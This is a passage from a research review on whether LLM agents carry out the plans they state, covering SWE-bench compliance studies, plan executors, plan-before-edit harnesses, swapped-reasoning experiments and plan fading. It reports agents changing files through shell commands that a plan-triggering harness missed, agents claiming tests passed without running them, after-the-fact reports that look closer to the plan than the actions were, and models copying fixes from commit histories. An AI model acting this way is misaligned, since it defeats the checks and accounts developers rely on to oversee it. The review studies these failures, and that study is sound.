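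Liu and colleagues had turned to SWE-bench Pro for the same reason. Because their models solved so few of its Python tasks, the researchers kept only the 31 that at least one model could solve with the standard workflow. On those, compliance was 13% lower on average than on SWE-bench Verified. The agents gave up early on writing tests to reproduce the bug and checked their patches with the repository's existing tests instead. The DeepSeek models often went back and forth between reading and patching and never reached validation. Scores were relatively high under the workflow without a reproduction phase, as expected, since the agents were skipping that phase anyway. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to tasks that are both harder and less contaminated, but 31 tasks are too few to tell which matters more. If difficulty is the main cause, developers should expect agents to depart from plans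 more on the jobs where a plan is most useful. If contamination is the main cause, the scores on SWE-bench Verified overstate how well agents comply on code they haven't seen.

OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks and finding about 30% of them broken. OpenAI notes that the best pass rate on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. It also reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from projects' commit histories.

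Broken tests affect the claims about success more than the compliance scores. Liu and colleagues compute compliance from the agent's actions, so a faulty test doesn't change the score. But it can make a correct fix count as a failure, and enough such errors would hide a real link between following the workflow and solving the issue. The risk is lower for their 31 tasks because at least one model passed each of them, though it may have done so from memory.

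Contamination can distort the compliance scores. Liu and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model on successful runs of the same tasks. Such a model could go through the four phases because it has seen them in that order with that bug. An agent that copied the original fix from a project's history would also score at or close to 1 if it wrote a failing test before pasting in the fix and reran the test afterwards.

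## Studies of plans that agents write for themselves

A fixed workflow is the same for every bug, so readers can't use it to predict what an agent will do about a particular one. Oota and colleagues studied plans that vary with the task. They had three open-weight models write a plan for each task and then do the work, and checked whether the models carried out the steps in the declared order. On bug-fixing tasks, they failed to do so about three-quarters of the time or more. This test measures compliance and is only indirect evidence about prediction, because an agent can break its declared order and still change exactly the files a reader expected.

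Oota and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, two sets of web-browsing tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They ran most configurations three times with different random seeds.

### Three conditions and four kinds of plan

With no plan, the model chose one action at a time, looking at each result before choosing the next, a loop known as ReAct. With a plan in view (Plan+ReAct in the study), the model first picked a kind of plan and wrote one, then ran the same loop with the plan in its context. The software did not force it to follow the plan. With an enforced plan, the harness passed the model's choice of plan to one of four executors, programs that control the order of the work by handing out the steps. The plan-in-view condition is closest to commercial plan mode after approval,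 when the model starts work with the plan file in its context.

A predefined plan is a complete list of steps that the agent doesn't revise. A sequential plan is also a list, but the agent may rewrite the remaining steps after each result. In a hierarchical plan, the agent splits the job into smaller and smaller subgoals until each is roughly one action. A search plan lists several alternative approaches. The executor tries each one from a fresh start, and then a judge model picks the best attempt. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 nearly always chose predefined or sequential plans, in roughly equal numbers.

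These plans were short, averaging about five steps, and probably quite general. The planner prompts for SWE-bench suggest steps such as locating the function that raises the error, reading the code around it, applying the smallest fix, and checking for other places that call the function. These four steps would suit almost any bug. The prompts tell the model to break down the fix from the issue text and don't mention reading the repository first, and a model that hasn't opened the code can rarely name the right file with confidence. In commercial plan mode, the agent investigates before it plans. Many of these plans may therefore be closer in content to SWE-agent's fixed workflow than to the plans a developer sees in Claude Code.

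### How the verifier scores a run

To score the plan-in-view runs, Oota and colleagues wrote a program they call a verifier. It drops any plan text that describes no action, then tries to pair each remaining step with an action in the trajectory. If it can pair every step in the declared order, the run counts as having kept its structure, even if the agent did other things in between. The program considers the possible pairings together instead of taking the first match for each step, so an early action that resembles a later step doesn't spoil the score. It leaves out runs where it finds nothing to score.

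The appendix describes the matching rules for each benchmark only in general terms, as comparisons of a step's intent and target with those of an action. Its worked examples all come from ALFWorld. In one, the plan is to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent tries one countertop, finds the mug on a second, and does the rest as planned. The extra stop costs nothing, so the run keeps its structure. In another, the agent has to heat a tomato and throw it away, and its plan has two routes, one for a tomato in the fridge and one for a tomato on the countertop. Both end at the garbage can. The agent finds the tomato on the countertop, spends most of its remaining actions opening, closing and using the microwave, and never goes to the garbage can. The last step has no match, so the run fails. (The appendix prints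 these traces without verdicts, which follow here from the stated rule.)

The verifier fails the whole run if a single step is missing or misplaced. But it doesn't penalize any amount of extra work, and it counts an action as a match even if the action didn't succeed.

Two people also judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs by hand. They agreed on 71, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa). The verifier agreed with each of them about as well, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. Oota and colleagues find this reassuring, since the program disagrees with people no more than people disagree with each other. But two careful readers often can't agree on whether an agent kept to its plan, even when the plan involves simple household objects. Nobody repeated the check on SWE-bench, where a step such as "read the surrounding code" is much vaguer than "take the mug". The rates below are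 therefore rough.

### Results on SWE-bench Verified

The table gives the percentage of plan-in-view runs that kept the declared structure, for all plans and then by number of steps.

| Model | Average steps | All plans | Up to 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4.8 | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
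| Gemma-4-26B | 5.6 | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |

The study's abstract gives a range of 22–45% across three of the four benchmarks, but Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench is well below that. The text also says WebArena plans average 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but the table gives 5.1 to 6.7, so parts of the text may be based on an earlier set of runs.

If each step had the same independent chance of matching, a rate of 25.4% for plans averaging 4.6 steps would imply a chance of about 74% per step. For Gemma it would be about 69%. A run that didn't match its plan may therefore still have carried out most of it, and a typical plan of four or five steps would have about one step missing or out of place. This is only a rough guide because steps are unlikely to be independent, but saying that three-quarters of runs broke the plan could make the same results sound worse than saying that about one step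 in four didn't match.

Longer plans generally fared worse. The exceptions were plans of eight to ten steps, where DeepSeek-V4's rate rose to 21.2%, though it varied widely between seeds, and Gemma's rose from 4.1% to 5.6%. However, plan length is confounded with plan type. DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged 11 steps and its predefined plans about four, so the long plans were disproportionately hierarchical, and hierarchical plans are more demanding for the agent.

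Some of the failures might be revisions that the plan allowed, because a sequential plan lets the agent change later steps as it learns more, but the verifier checks its actions against the original list. Such revisions probably don't explain most of the failures, since predefined plans, which the models had committed to follow without changes, did only slightly better. With DeepSeek-V4, 29.6% of predefined plans kept their structure, against 23.0% of sequential plans. With Qwen3.6, the figures were 28.2% and 21.4%.

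Agents seem to find it harder to keep to their plans when coding than when browsing the web. DeepSeek-V4 kept the structure of 68.7% of its four- and five-step plans on WebArena, compared with 25.6% on SWE-bench. But the two benchmarks use different matching rules, and there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from the rules.

### What a broken order means for the files

Suppose an agent plans the four steps suggested in the prompt: locate the function, read the code around it, apply the fix, and check for other callers. It finds the function in `parser.py`, reads it, checks for other callers, finds none, and then fixes `parser.py`. The verifier fails this run because the agent didn't search for callers after the edit. But a developer who expected a small change to one file got one, and checking for callers first was arguably better engineering.

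An agent could follow the four steps in order but edit the wrong function, change three unrelated files, and finish by searching for callers. Extra actions don't count, so this run would probably keep its structure, but nearly everything in the finished change would surprise the developer.

The structure score therefore doesn't show whether a plan forecasts files well or badly. None of the study's other measures compares the files in a plan with the files the agent edited, and steps like "apply the minimal fix" don't specify a file to compare. Oota and colleagues intend to release their trajectories, which would allow that comparison for any plans that do name files.

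A broken order can still matter to a developer. If the agent skips the final search for callers, it may leave the bug elsewhere in the code, while a developer who read the plan would reasonably assume the agent had done the search.

### What happens when the harness enforces the plan

In the main SWE-bench result, DeepSeek-V4 solved 44% of tasks when its plan was enforced and 36% when the plan was only in view, a gain of about 41 tasks out of 500. The 44% comes from using the hierarchical executor on every task, whatever kind of plan the model would have chosen. The table shows the share of tasks solved with this setup and with the alternatives.

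| Model | No plan | Plan in view | Predefined executor | Hierarchical executor | Executor the model chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.384 | 0.360 | 0.372 | 0.442 | 0.415 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.179 | 0.223 | 0.303 | 0.330 | 0.313 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.127 | 0.126 | 0.247 | 0.290 | 0.257 |

DeepSeek-V4 and Gemma did no better with a plan in view than with no plan. The hierarchical executor was the best of the four for every model, but Oota and colleagues identified it after seeing the results, which slightly overstates its advantage. The gains were smaller when each model chose its own kind of plan. There was also no sign that these choices fit the tasks, since shuffling them among the tasks barely changed success rates.

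The gain probably does not come from following the plan. The predefined executor follows a plan most literally, but DeepSeek-V4 solved only 0.372 of the tasks with it, which is within the variation between seeds of the plan-in-view result. The two weaker models, however, gained a good deal from it. The hierarchical executor also generally uses more model calls and more text than the plain loop, and extra attempts can raise scores without any plan. When Oota and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4 three times with no plan and had a judge pick one of the three results, it solved 0.410 of the tasks, nearly as many as with the executor it had chosen for itself.

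"Enforced" is also a strong word for what the executors do. They issue the steps in order, but the instructions for the predefined executor on SWE-bench describe each step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and tell the model to ignore it if the fix needs something else. The verifier doesn't score these runs because the harness issues the steps in the correct order by design, but that doesn't guarantee that the model followed them.

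Plan adherence measures how much of their plans the agents completed under the executors. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed 87% of the steps in its predefined plans. On SWE-bench it completed 30%, or 1.4 of 4.8 steps, and finished the whole plan in 1% of runs. For hierarchical plans it completed 2 of 13.7 steps. Qwen3.6 did about as poorly. So the executor that solved the most tasks was also the one under which agents completed the smallest share of their plans. Oota and colleagues attribute the low completion to the size of the plans and the cap of 24 actions per run. The SWE-bench adherence figures come from a single seed.

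Sequential plans scored 100% on the same measure. This is probably because, under the scoring instructions, an agent that rewrites its remaining steps is judged against the rewritten version. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the agent followed the plan a developer would have approved at the start.

The two measures also give very different results for DeepSeek-V4. When the plan was only shown to it, the model matched every step, in order, of 29.6% of its predefined plans. When the harness handed out the steps, the model completed every step of 1% of them. The difference may come partly from how the executor divides a small budget among the steps, and partly from the verifier, which accepts an attempt, whereas the adherence score requires evidence of completion. The share of runs in which an agent "did what it planned" depends heavily on how it is measured.

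### Plans that look good

Oota and colleagues also had a language model grade plans from 0 to 3 before execution, using only the goal, the available tools and the plan. This is close to what a developer does when approving a plan. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of the chores in the plan-in-view condition, where its plans averaged 2.84, and 91% with its search plans, which averaged 2.53. Within each condition, the correlation between a plan's grade and success on its task never exceeded 0.18.

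Most of the averages were above 2.4, and with so little variation a correlation would be hard to detect. The judge was also a mid-sized model grading plans for household chores, and a developer who knows the codebase may be a much better judge. Still, a plan in this study could be clear, feasible and well ordered while revealing almost nothing about whether the agent would succeed.

### Three open-weight models and the commercial agents

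All three models are far weaker than the best commercial ones. Without a plan, they solved between 13% and 38% of SWE-bench Verified, while the Trae agent in Mehtiyev and Assunção's collection solved 78%. A model that often fails to fix the bug will often depart from its plan too, but a more capable model might not.

The study's setup differs from commercial practice in several ways, some of which could make plans more predictive and others less. Commercial agents investigate before they plan, which should make their plans more accurate. They can also run tests, which Oota and colleagues blocked on SWE-bench. Failing tests are probably the most common good reason to depart from a plan, so commercial agents may deviate more often and with better reason. Their runs are also longer. Even at low effort, Claude Opus 4.8's average run in Claude Code exceeded the 24 actions allowed in this study.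 By default, the models in the study could not see their own earlier reasoning and had to continue from only the plan and the results, which may have made it easier to lose track of what they were doing.

The safer conclusion is that putting a plan in a model's context doesn't make the model carry it out. Most commercial tools also supply the plan this way, but the 25% is not a reliable estimate for Claude Code or Cursor.

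### When the plan arrives

A plan can predict an edit only if it is written before the edit. *Before the First Edit?* (Varun, 2026) examines harnesses that are supposed to obtain a plan before the agent first changes the source code. When a request from the agent looks like an edit, the harness holds it, has a model write a plan, shows the agent the plan, and lets the agent choose its next action again.

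The weak point is detecting edits, because an agent can change a file with a shell command, a copy operation or a short script as well as with the editing tool. Varun tested this with 39 prepared actions, 24 of which changed source files. A harness that watched only the editing tools triggered a plan before 3 of the 24 changes. Watching for certain words in shell commands raised that to 9. Holding every request caught all 24, but also triggered a plan before the 15 actions that changed nothing. Varun chose awkward commands on purpose, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary agents.

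Results with real agents were less dramatic. Varun ran Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, a small coding model, 76 times on 19 tasks. It changed Python source in 15 runs, and in all 15 the plan came before the first change. But the model made all of these changes through the editing tool, so the runs didn't test changes made by other means, which were the weak point. The 15 runs also fell short of Varun's target of 20.

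Recorded runs of a larger system, PAUSE, show that agents sometimes change code without first writing a plan. PAUSE, which Patel and colleagues released with the runs in 2026, asks for a plan when the agent first tries to edit source code. Varun analyzed 500 of the runs in a harness called Pi and found that 239 never triggered a plan. Of those, 136 ended with changes to existing Python files, which is 27% of all the runs. In another harness, OpenHands, this happened in 1 run in 500. It isn't necessarily a malfunction, because PAUSE is only meant to ask for a plan at certain editing requests. In at least one further run, on the mathematics library SymPy, source text changed before the agent produced its plan.

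Varun also checked whether the agents edited the same file as the human fix. They did in 12 of the 15 runs with the 14B model. These were small bugs whose human fixes touched a single file, so an observer who could find the faulty file from the issue text would often have predicted the agent's edit without a plan. Plans help predict which file an agent will edit only if they do better than that observer. In an earlier experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the agent edited the same file as the human fix in 7 of 13 runs.

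In the same experiments, an agent's first reply was a poor predictor of its exact actions. In 38 pairs of 14B runs, the two runs shared a task and random seed and differed only in the rule for requesting a plan. The model's first reply was identical within every pair, but no pair executed the same full sequence of actions. The plans came at different times, which may explain some of the divergence. But when Varun repeated runs under the same rule with different seeds, 12 of 38 pairs began with identical text and only one pair executed identical actions.

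Those runs used a randomness setting of 0.7. With the 7B model and the setting at zero, 108 of 120 pairs executed identical sequences, but no run was longer than eight actions. Bjarnason and colleagues studied much longer runs and saw them diverge early even at zero. It is therefore unreasonable to expect a plan to predict the exact list of commands at ordinary settings. Whether it can do so at zero seems to depend on the model, the server and the length of the run.

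### From an announced tool call to the next action

Agents also make much smaller plans. Before many tool calls, the model writes a sentence such as "I'll run the parser tests". A mismatch between that sentence and the call is harder to justify than a departure from a larger plan, because the agent learns nothing new in between.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "action mismatch" for an action that contradicts or fails to fit the purpose the agent stated just before it. Their method has a language model compare the stated purpose with the tool, its arguments and a description of the action, and sort any mismatch into one of four types. An agent that says it will run the parser's tests might instead search for the word "parser" (the wrong tool), start editing without running any tests (a missing action), run a syntax check (a substitution), or write that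 the tests passed without having run them (progress it only claims). Running the printer's tests would be a wrong parameter, which has no type of its own, though the model sees the arguments and could catch it. Bi and colleagues treat badly formed calls and calls that crash as separate kinds of failure.

Their work can't show how often agents do this unprompted, because they built their test set by injecting faults into successful runs and chose how often each fault occurred. Counting these cases automatically is also difficult. GPT-5.1 identified the cause of failure 18% of the time when given whole trajectories from their data, and their structured method reached between 28% and 54% on the injected faults. Finding the decisive error in a long run is harder than comparing one sentence with one call, but a mismatch rate based on a model's judgement would still need checking by hand.

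A related problem occurs when the model requests the action it announced but the harness can't carry it out, as with GPT-5's calls to an editing tool that SWE-agent doesn't have. Varun found something similar in the 136 Pi runs that changed Python files without triggering a plan. In 128 of them, the agent's request to edit a file that it later changed had returned an error, and in 125 the cause was the same formatting mistake. Varun selected these runs because they didn't trigger a plan, so the proportion doesn't apply to Pi in general.

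In 90 of the 136 runs, the failed request came before a shell command that appears to write to the same file. In those runs, a forecast based on the agent's stated intention would have been wrong about its next successful tool call but right about which file would change.

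## Experiments that swap, remove or discard the plan

A recorded run can't show that the plan caused the actions that match it, because the agent's habits may have shaped both. Liu and colleagues saw some agents go through the phases of a workflow that was no longer in the prompt.

A mismatch is just as hard to interpret. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) studied recorded runs and found that agents abandoned about a quarter of the steps they had stated, and that people were no more likely to intervene after an agent had abandoned a step. When an agent had departed from its plan, the report it wrote afterwards tended to be closer to the plan than its actions were, so a developer who compares the plan with that report will probably overestimate how closely the agent followed it. But recorded runs can't show how many of the other steps the agents carried out because they had planned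 them.

An experimenter can test whether a plan influences what an agent does by changing the plan and holding everything else fixed. If the agent's actions then differ by more than they do between runs with the same plan, the change in the plan caused the difference. A plan that controls what the agent does next also helps a reader predict the agent's actions, even if the reader already knows its habits.

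### Two plans that differ in one priority

Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, looked for points in a task where an agent can look up two useful things in either order without changing any records. In one travel task, the agent has a list of hotels in Paris. One plan tells it to investigate the hotels' ratings first, and the other tells it to investigate their prices first. The plans differ only in that word, and both include choosing the highest-rated hotel under a price limit and adding a calendar reminder. In a third condition, the agent gets the same task with no plan.

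Li and colleagues used 160 tasks: 96 from a simulation of customer service for a shop, 28 from one for an airline, and 36 from AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications for travel, messaging, email and banking. Each task had two wordings of the plan pair. For each wording, they ran both plans twice and the no-plan condition once with each of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, for a total of 3,200 runs. They call each run a decision window, because it stops as soon as the agent looks up one of the two targets or does something else that ends the test, such as replying without looking anything up.

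Call the targets A and B, and let p(A | plan A) be the share of runs in which the agent looks up A first when its plan gives A priority. The effect of switching priorities is

switch effect = p(A | plan A) − p(A | plan B)

A researcher who only deletes the plan measures something else:

removal effect = p(A | plan A) − p(A | no plan)

To connect the two, subtract p(A | no plan) from the switch effect and add it back:

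switch effect = [p(A | plan A) − p(A | no plan)] + [p(A | no plan) − p(A | plan B)]

The first bracket is the removal effect. The second is the difference between the agent's default behaviour and its behaviour under the other plan. The identity holds for any three probabilities, but it explains how an agent can respond strongly to plans and still hardly react when somebody deletes one. If the agent looks up A 85% of the time without a plan, a plan to look up A can't raise that by more than 15 percentage points, however closely the agent follows it.

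Luna came close to that case on the retail tasks. It looked up A first in 90.89% of runs with the A plan, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% with the B plan. The removal effect is 90.89 − 84.90 = 5.99 points, and the distance from the default to the B plan is 84.90 − 0.26 = 84.64 points. They add up to the switch effect of 90.63 points. Somebody who compared only the A plan with no plan could conclude that plans barely affect Luna, a mistake Li and colleagues call the default trap.

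The table gives results for all six combinations of tasks and model. The first three columns of figures show how often the agent looked up A first, in percent, and the last three show effects in percentage points.

| Tasks and model | A plan | No plan | B plan | Switch effect | Removing the A plan | Removing the B plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Luna | 90.9 | 84.9 | 0.3 | 90.6 | 6.0 | 91.4 |
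| Retail, mini | 81.3 | 75.5 | 4.4 | 76.8 | 5.7 | 76.3 |
| Airline, Luna | 99.1 | 89.3 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 9.8 | 100.0 |
| Airline, mini | 95.5 | 71.4 | 2.7 | 92.9 | 24.1 | 92.0 |
| AgentDojo, Luna | 85.4 | 66.7 | 18.1 | 67.4 | 18.8 | 48.6 |
| AgentDojo, mini | 87.5 | 66.7 | 18.8 | 68.8 | 20.8 | 57.6 |

The last column measures how much less often the agent looked up B once it lost the B plan. The two removal effects don't add up exactly to the switch effect, because the agent sometimes looked up neither A nor B. On the retail tasks, Luna did something else in 12.50% of runs without a plan and in 5.73% with the B plan, so the 6.77-point difference must be subtracted from the sum: 5.99 + 91.41 − 6.77 = 90.63.

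Run-to-run variation was much smaller than the switch effects. When a model ran twice on a retail task with the same plan, the outcomes differed about 5% of the time for Luna and about 13% for GPT-5.4 mini. These figures estimate the limit on how well a plan can predict the outcome, though only for a single choice between two obvious targets. Luna also didn't always follow its plan. In the Paris hotel task with its first wording, it asked for prices in all five runs, including the two whose plan put ratings first.

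### The same plan can look idle or decisive

In the customer service tasks, an agent often works through a list of the customer's orders or reservations, and without a plan it tends to start at the top. Li and colleagues tested this on 40 of these tasks, adding Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as a third model. Record A was first in the list and record B was last. They then reversed the list and changed nothing else.

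Without a plan, Luna's choice of A on the retail tasks fell from 96.7% to 0.0% when the order of the options changed. Across the three models and two kinds of task, the fall was between 63.3 and 98.3 points. The effect of switching plans stayed between 96.7 and 100 points in both orders. So Luna followed the plans equally well throughout, but the measured effect of removing the A plan rose from 3.3 points to 100, and that of removing the B plan fell from 100 to 0. A coding agent might similarly open the first file in a list of search results. If so, changing how the search tool sorts its results could change the effect that a study measures by deleting the plan.

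The steering doesn't require a plan with steps. In another set of runs, the three models received only the sentence that set the priority and still showed switch effects of 86.7 to 100 points on the retail and airline tasks. The surrounding text also affected behavior. When Li and colleagues kept it but replaced the priority with a neutral reminder, GPT-5.4 mini looked up A first 26.7 points more often on the airline tasks than it did with no plan. Deleting a whole plan therefore removes the effect of the surrounding text as well as that of the priority.

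Controlling the agents' first choice did not clearly help them finish more tasks. Li and colleagues ran the agents to the end of 40 tasks, for 1,080 runs in all. On the retail tasks, Luna had a switch effect of 93.3 points, but it succeeded in 80.0% of runs without a plan, 77.8% with the A plan and 75.6% with the B plan. On the airline tasks, Gemini followed the priority perfectly, but its success rates in the same order were 30.8%, 30.8% and 33.3%, and it used about 50% more tokens with either plan than without one. Over all models and tasks, the change in success relative to no plan ranged from −19.4 to +8.3 points. Every interval for the retail and airline tasks included or touched zero, but with only 15 and 13 tasks, the experiment can't rule out a real benefit or harm. A large effect of priorities on success would have been surprising anyway, because Li and colleagues chose points where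 either order was acceptable.

### What a reader gains from a plan that departs from the default

These numbers give a rough estimate of how much reading the plan improves a forecast. Suppose a forecaster knows Luna's habits on the retail tasks and always guesses A. When Luna has the A plan, that guess is right 90.89% of the time, and reading the plan would not change it. When Luna has the B plan, guessing A is right 0.26% of the time, while a forecaster who reads the plan and guesses B is right 94.01% of the time. Reading the B plan therefore improves accuracy by almost 94 percentage points, although Luna follows the two plans about equally often.

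However, the agents did not write their own plans. Luna drafted the plans for the main study and GPT-5.4 mini drafted those for the later studies, with AI-assisted review. The agents received them through the channel that applications use to give a model instructions, so an agent that followed its plan was obeying instructions, not predicting its own behaviour. The tasks were customer service and office work, not programming, and the main study measured one early choice between two harmless options.

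A coding plan that a developer has edited before approving it is the closest match, since an edit usually asks for something the agent hadn't proposed. The results suggest that the agent will often act on such an edit, at least at first. An unedited plan is probably more like the A plan, so deleting it might change little.

### Acting on reasoning written for another situation

Two studies replaced the reasoning a model writes just before a command. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system with three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked one. Occasionally a background job flips a lock and announces which file it changed but not the new setting, so the agent has to work out the current state from the history.

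Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked or unlocked, and had the model reason about each. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 9 of 104. With their own reasoning about the locked file, neither model ever moved it. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version instead, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41. With that same reasoning, they moved the file in 45 and 41 pairs when it really was unlocked. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed altered whether the file moved in at most two pairs.

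The models differed when the job had also flipped the file's lock once, which made the correct setting the opposite of the one stated at the start. The table shows how many times each model moved the file, out of 122 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Reasoning before the command | Qwen3-8B, file locked | Qwen3-8B, file unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, file locked | Qwen3.5-9B, file unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
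| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Its own | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| Written for the other version | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

Qwen3-8B again did what the swapped-in reasoning implied. The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, and the middle row suggests why. The model's own reasoning made it more cautious about moving the file in either state, so the two sets of reasoning led to nearly the same behaviour.

Mouseli and Moayedi also tried changing only the statements about the lock. The agent's decision on whether to move the file differed in just one pair. In one edited case, the text listed a file as unlocked but still concluded that the agent shouldn't touch it, and the agent left it alone. The agent seems to act more on the conclusion about what to do than on the facts listed before it. If so, in a plan for a code change, "edit `parser.py`" would predict the next action better than the diagnosis above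 it.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found a similar effect with a different model and task. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moves through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They took the prompt from one decision, attached part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move, and made the model choose immediately. Over 396 such pairs, the average probability of the move from the borrowed reasoning was 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they attached. The move the model had originally made from that prompt averaged 0.13 to 0.17.

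They also added a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was the right one. When the model assigned a probability below 0.7 to the move it would eventually make, its top choice switched every time, and when that probability was 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. Text therefore has less influence when the model already leans strongly the other way. In both studies the model had to act straight after reading the borrowed text, and an agent with room to keep thinking might have spotted the mistake.

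Reasoning written just before a command plans a single step. A plan that a developer approves is older by the time the agent acts on it, and the facts behind it may have changed. Mouseli and Moayedi also tested this situation, using short notes that the agent had written on earlier turns. In 75 cases the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the background job then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when its notes stayed in the prompt and in 10 when they were removed. Qwen3.5-9B moved it in 17 cases with its notes. Fresh reasoning helped, but Qwen3-8B with its notes still moved the file in 21 cases. An agent can keep acting on an old statement after it has become false, and in such a run, following the plan closely would be a mistake.

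### How long a plan's effect lasts

A plan written at the start of a long job has to compete with everything that enters the context later. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, studied this by looking inside the model. They ran Llama-3.1-70B on 80 household tasks in ALFWorld and, before its second action, asked it for a step-by-step plan. They then replayed the same run with the request and the plan cut out, keeping every later action and result identical. Just before each action, they compared the model's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes while reading the text) in the two versions:

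contrast = 1 − cosine similarity of the two hidden states

The contrast is 0 if the two states point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. Before the plan, the two versions are identical and the contrast was practically zero. It averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, on 20 tasks, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

Mehta and Datta warn against concluding that the plan loses most of its influence after one step. Cutting out the plan also shortens the history, shifts the position of everything after it and removes a question and answer from the conversation, so some of the contrast may be unrelated to the plan's content. From the second action on, the replay also includes what the agent wrote while following the plan, such as a remark that it will now take the mug to the sink. That puts part of the plan back into the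 version meant to lack it, so the contrast shrinks even if the plan matters as much as before. They say they would need controls such as filler of the same length or a shuffled plan to separate these effects.

The pattern didn't hold for Qwen3-32B, which writes out its thinking. In an exploratory set of 15 tasks, its contrast grew to about 0.13 over longer runs. Models that reason at length before each action, as most current coding agents do, may keep restating the plan. Removing that reasoning from only one version confounds the comparison, because the two histories then differ even before the plan. In one collection where Mehta and Datta did this, the contrast at one layer was already 0.02 before any plan existed.

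A change in hidden states also doesn't imply a change in behaviour. In the replay, Mehta and Datta discarded whatever the model would have done without the plan, so the experiment can't show whether its next action would have differed. In 31 runs where another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged that the agent had departed from its plan, the contrast usually fell below a low threshold before the first departure, by 4.45 steps on average. But Mehta and Datta chose those runs because the agent departed, and the contrast may fade just as early when the agent keeps to its plan. These results are consistent with a plan losing influence as the context grows, but don't establish it.

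### Keeping the plan and losing the rest

When agents on long jobs run out of context, their harnesses summarise or delete old messages. In a separate test, Mehta and Datta ran Llama-3.1-70B on 30 household tasks, five times each, under four policies.

| What stays in the context | Successful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| Standing instructions and the last four messages | 33 of 150 | 22.0% |
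| The same, plus the plan | 31 of 150 | 20.7% |
| The same, plus reminders of the plan when a detector called for them | 37 of 150 | 24.7% |

Deleting old messages cut the agent's successes by more than half, and keeping the plan restored none of them. An agent that still has its list of steps but has lost track of which cupboards it has opened will probably search them again. In another test, with no messages deleted, repeatedly putting the plan back into the context changed the number of solved tasks by at most one out of 30. Liu and colleagues did find a gain from repeating the workflow to coding agents, but the tasks and models were different.

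Mehta and Datta acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison. They no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they give no margins of error. The policies left different amounts of text in the context, and the test used a different prompt from the hidden-state experiment. Deleting old messages removed the agent's observations and actions along with the plan, so the drop from 56.7% to 22.0% does not isolate the effect of losing the plan. They also measured only success, so the results would not show whether an agent left with only a plan followed it more closely than before but still failed.

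The result is relevant to Claude Code's option to clear the planning context once the user approves the plan. A coding agent can recover lost information by rereading the repository, which is easier than walking back through the rooms of a household. But if the plan omits what the agent ruled out while investigating, the agent may try it again, and the developer will see work that the plan didn't mention.

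### Removing or correcting plans in coding tasks

Most of these experiments don't involve code, but Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed planning from a coding agent in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. In their harness, the model writes a plan before acting, can update it at any time, and sees the latest version at every turn. For the comparison runs, they removed the plan, the instructions to write one and the tool for updating it, and left the rest of the harness unchanged.

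The models were Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3. Planning raised the success rate of weaker models, mostly because runs lasted long enough for the agent to attempt an edit. For stronger models, it had little effect on accuracy but lowered the cost, mainly by cutting repeated checks after the edit. Fan and colleagues conclude that planning changes where a run stops. A developer could therefore expect a stronger agent with this kind of plan to do less checking at the end, whatever steps the plan contains.

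But this experiment removes the plan, and *The Default Trap* shows how little removal can reveal. If a strong model's plan lists what the model would do anyway, removing it will hardly change the result, even though the model might faithfully follow a different plan. The experiment also measures success and cost rather than the agent's actions, and two runs can both pass after editing different files.

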